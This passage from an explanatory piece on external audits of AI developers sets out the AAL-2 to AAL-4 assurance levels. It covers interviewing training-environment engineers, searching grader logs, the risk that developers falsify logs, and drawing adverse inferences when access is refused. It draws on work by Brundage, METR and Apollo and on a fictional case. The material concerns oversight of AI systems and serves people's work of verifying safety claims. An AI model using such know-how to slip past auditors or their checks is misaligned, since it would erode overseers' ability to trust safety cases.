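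AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and verify most or all of a safety case. But the paper's list of AAL-2 interviewees omits the engineers who build training environments, one of whom exposed the fictional error. A developer could cite this omission to refuse the interview, so the contract should name those engineers. An AAL-3 auditor could interview all of them and search the grader's complete logs. AAL-4 is for cases where the developer might have falsified the logs.

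Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 if significant investment began soon. Charnock and colleagues describe METR assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI that lasted three weeks and six days on site, well short of the months that AAL-2 requires. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, which is long enough, but its work there was much narrower in scope.

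If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. If the fictional developer had refused without good reason to hand over the checkpoint record, the auditor should have kept its estimate at 86% or raised it.
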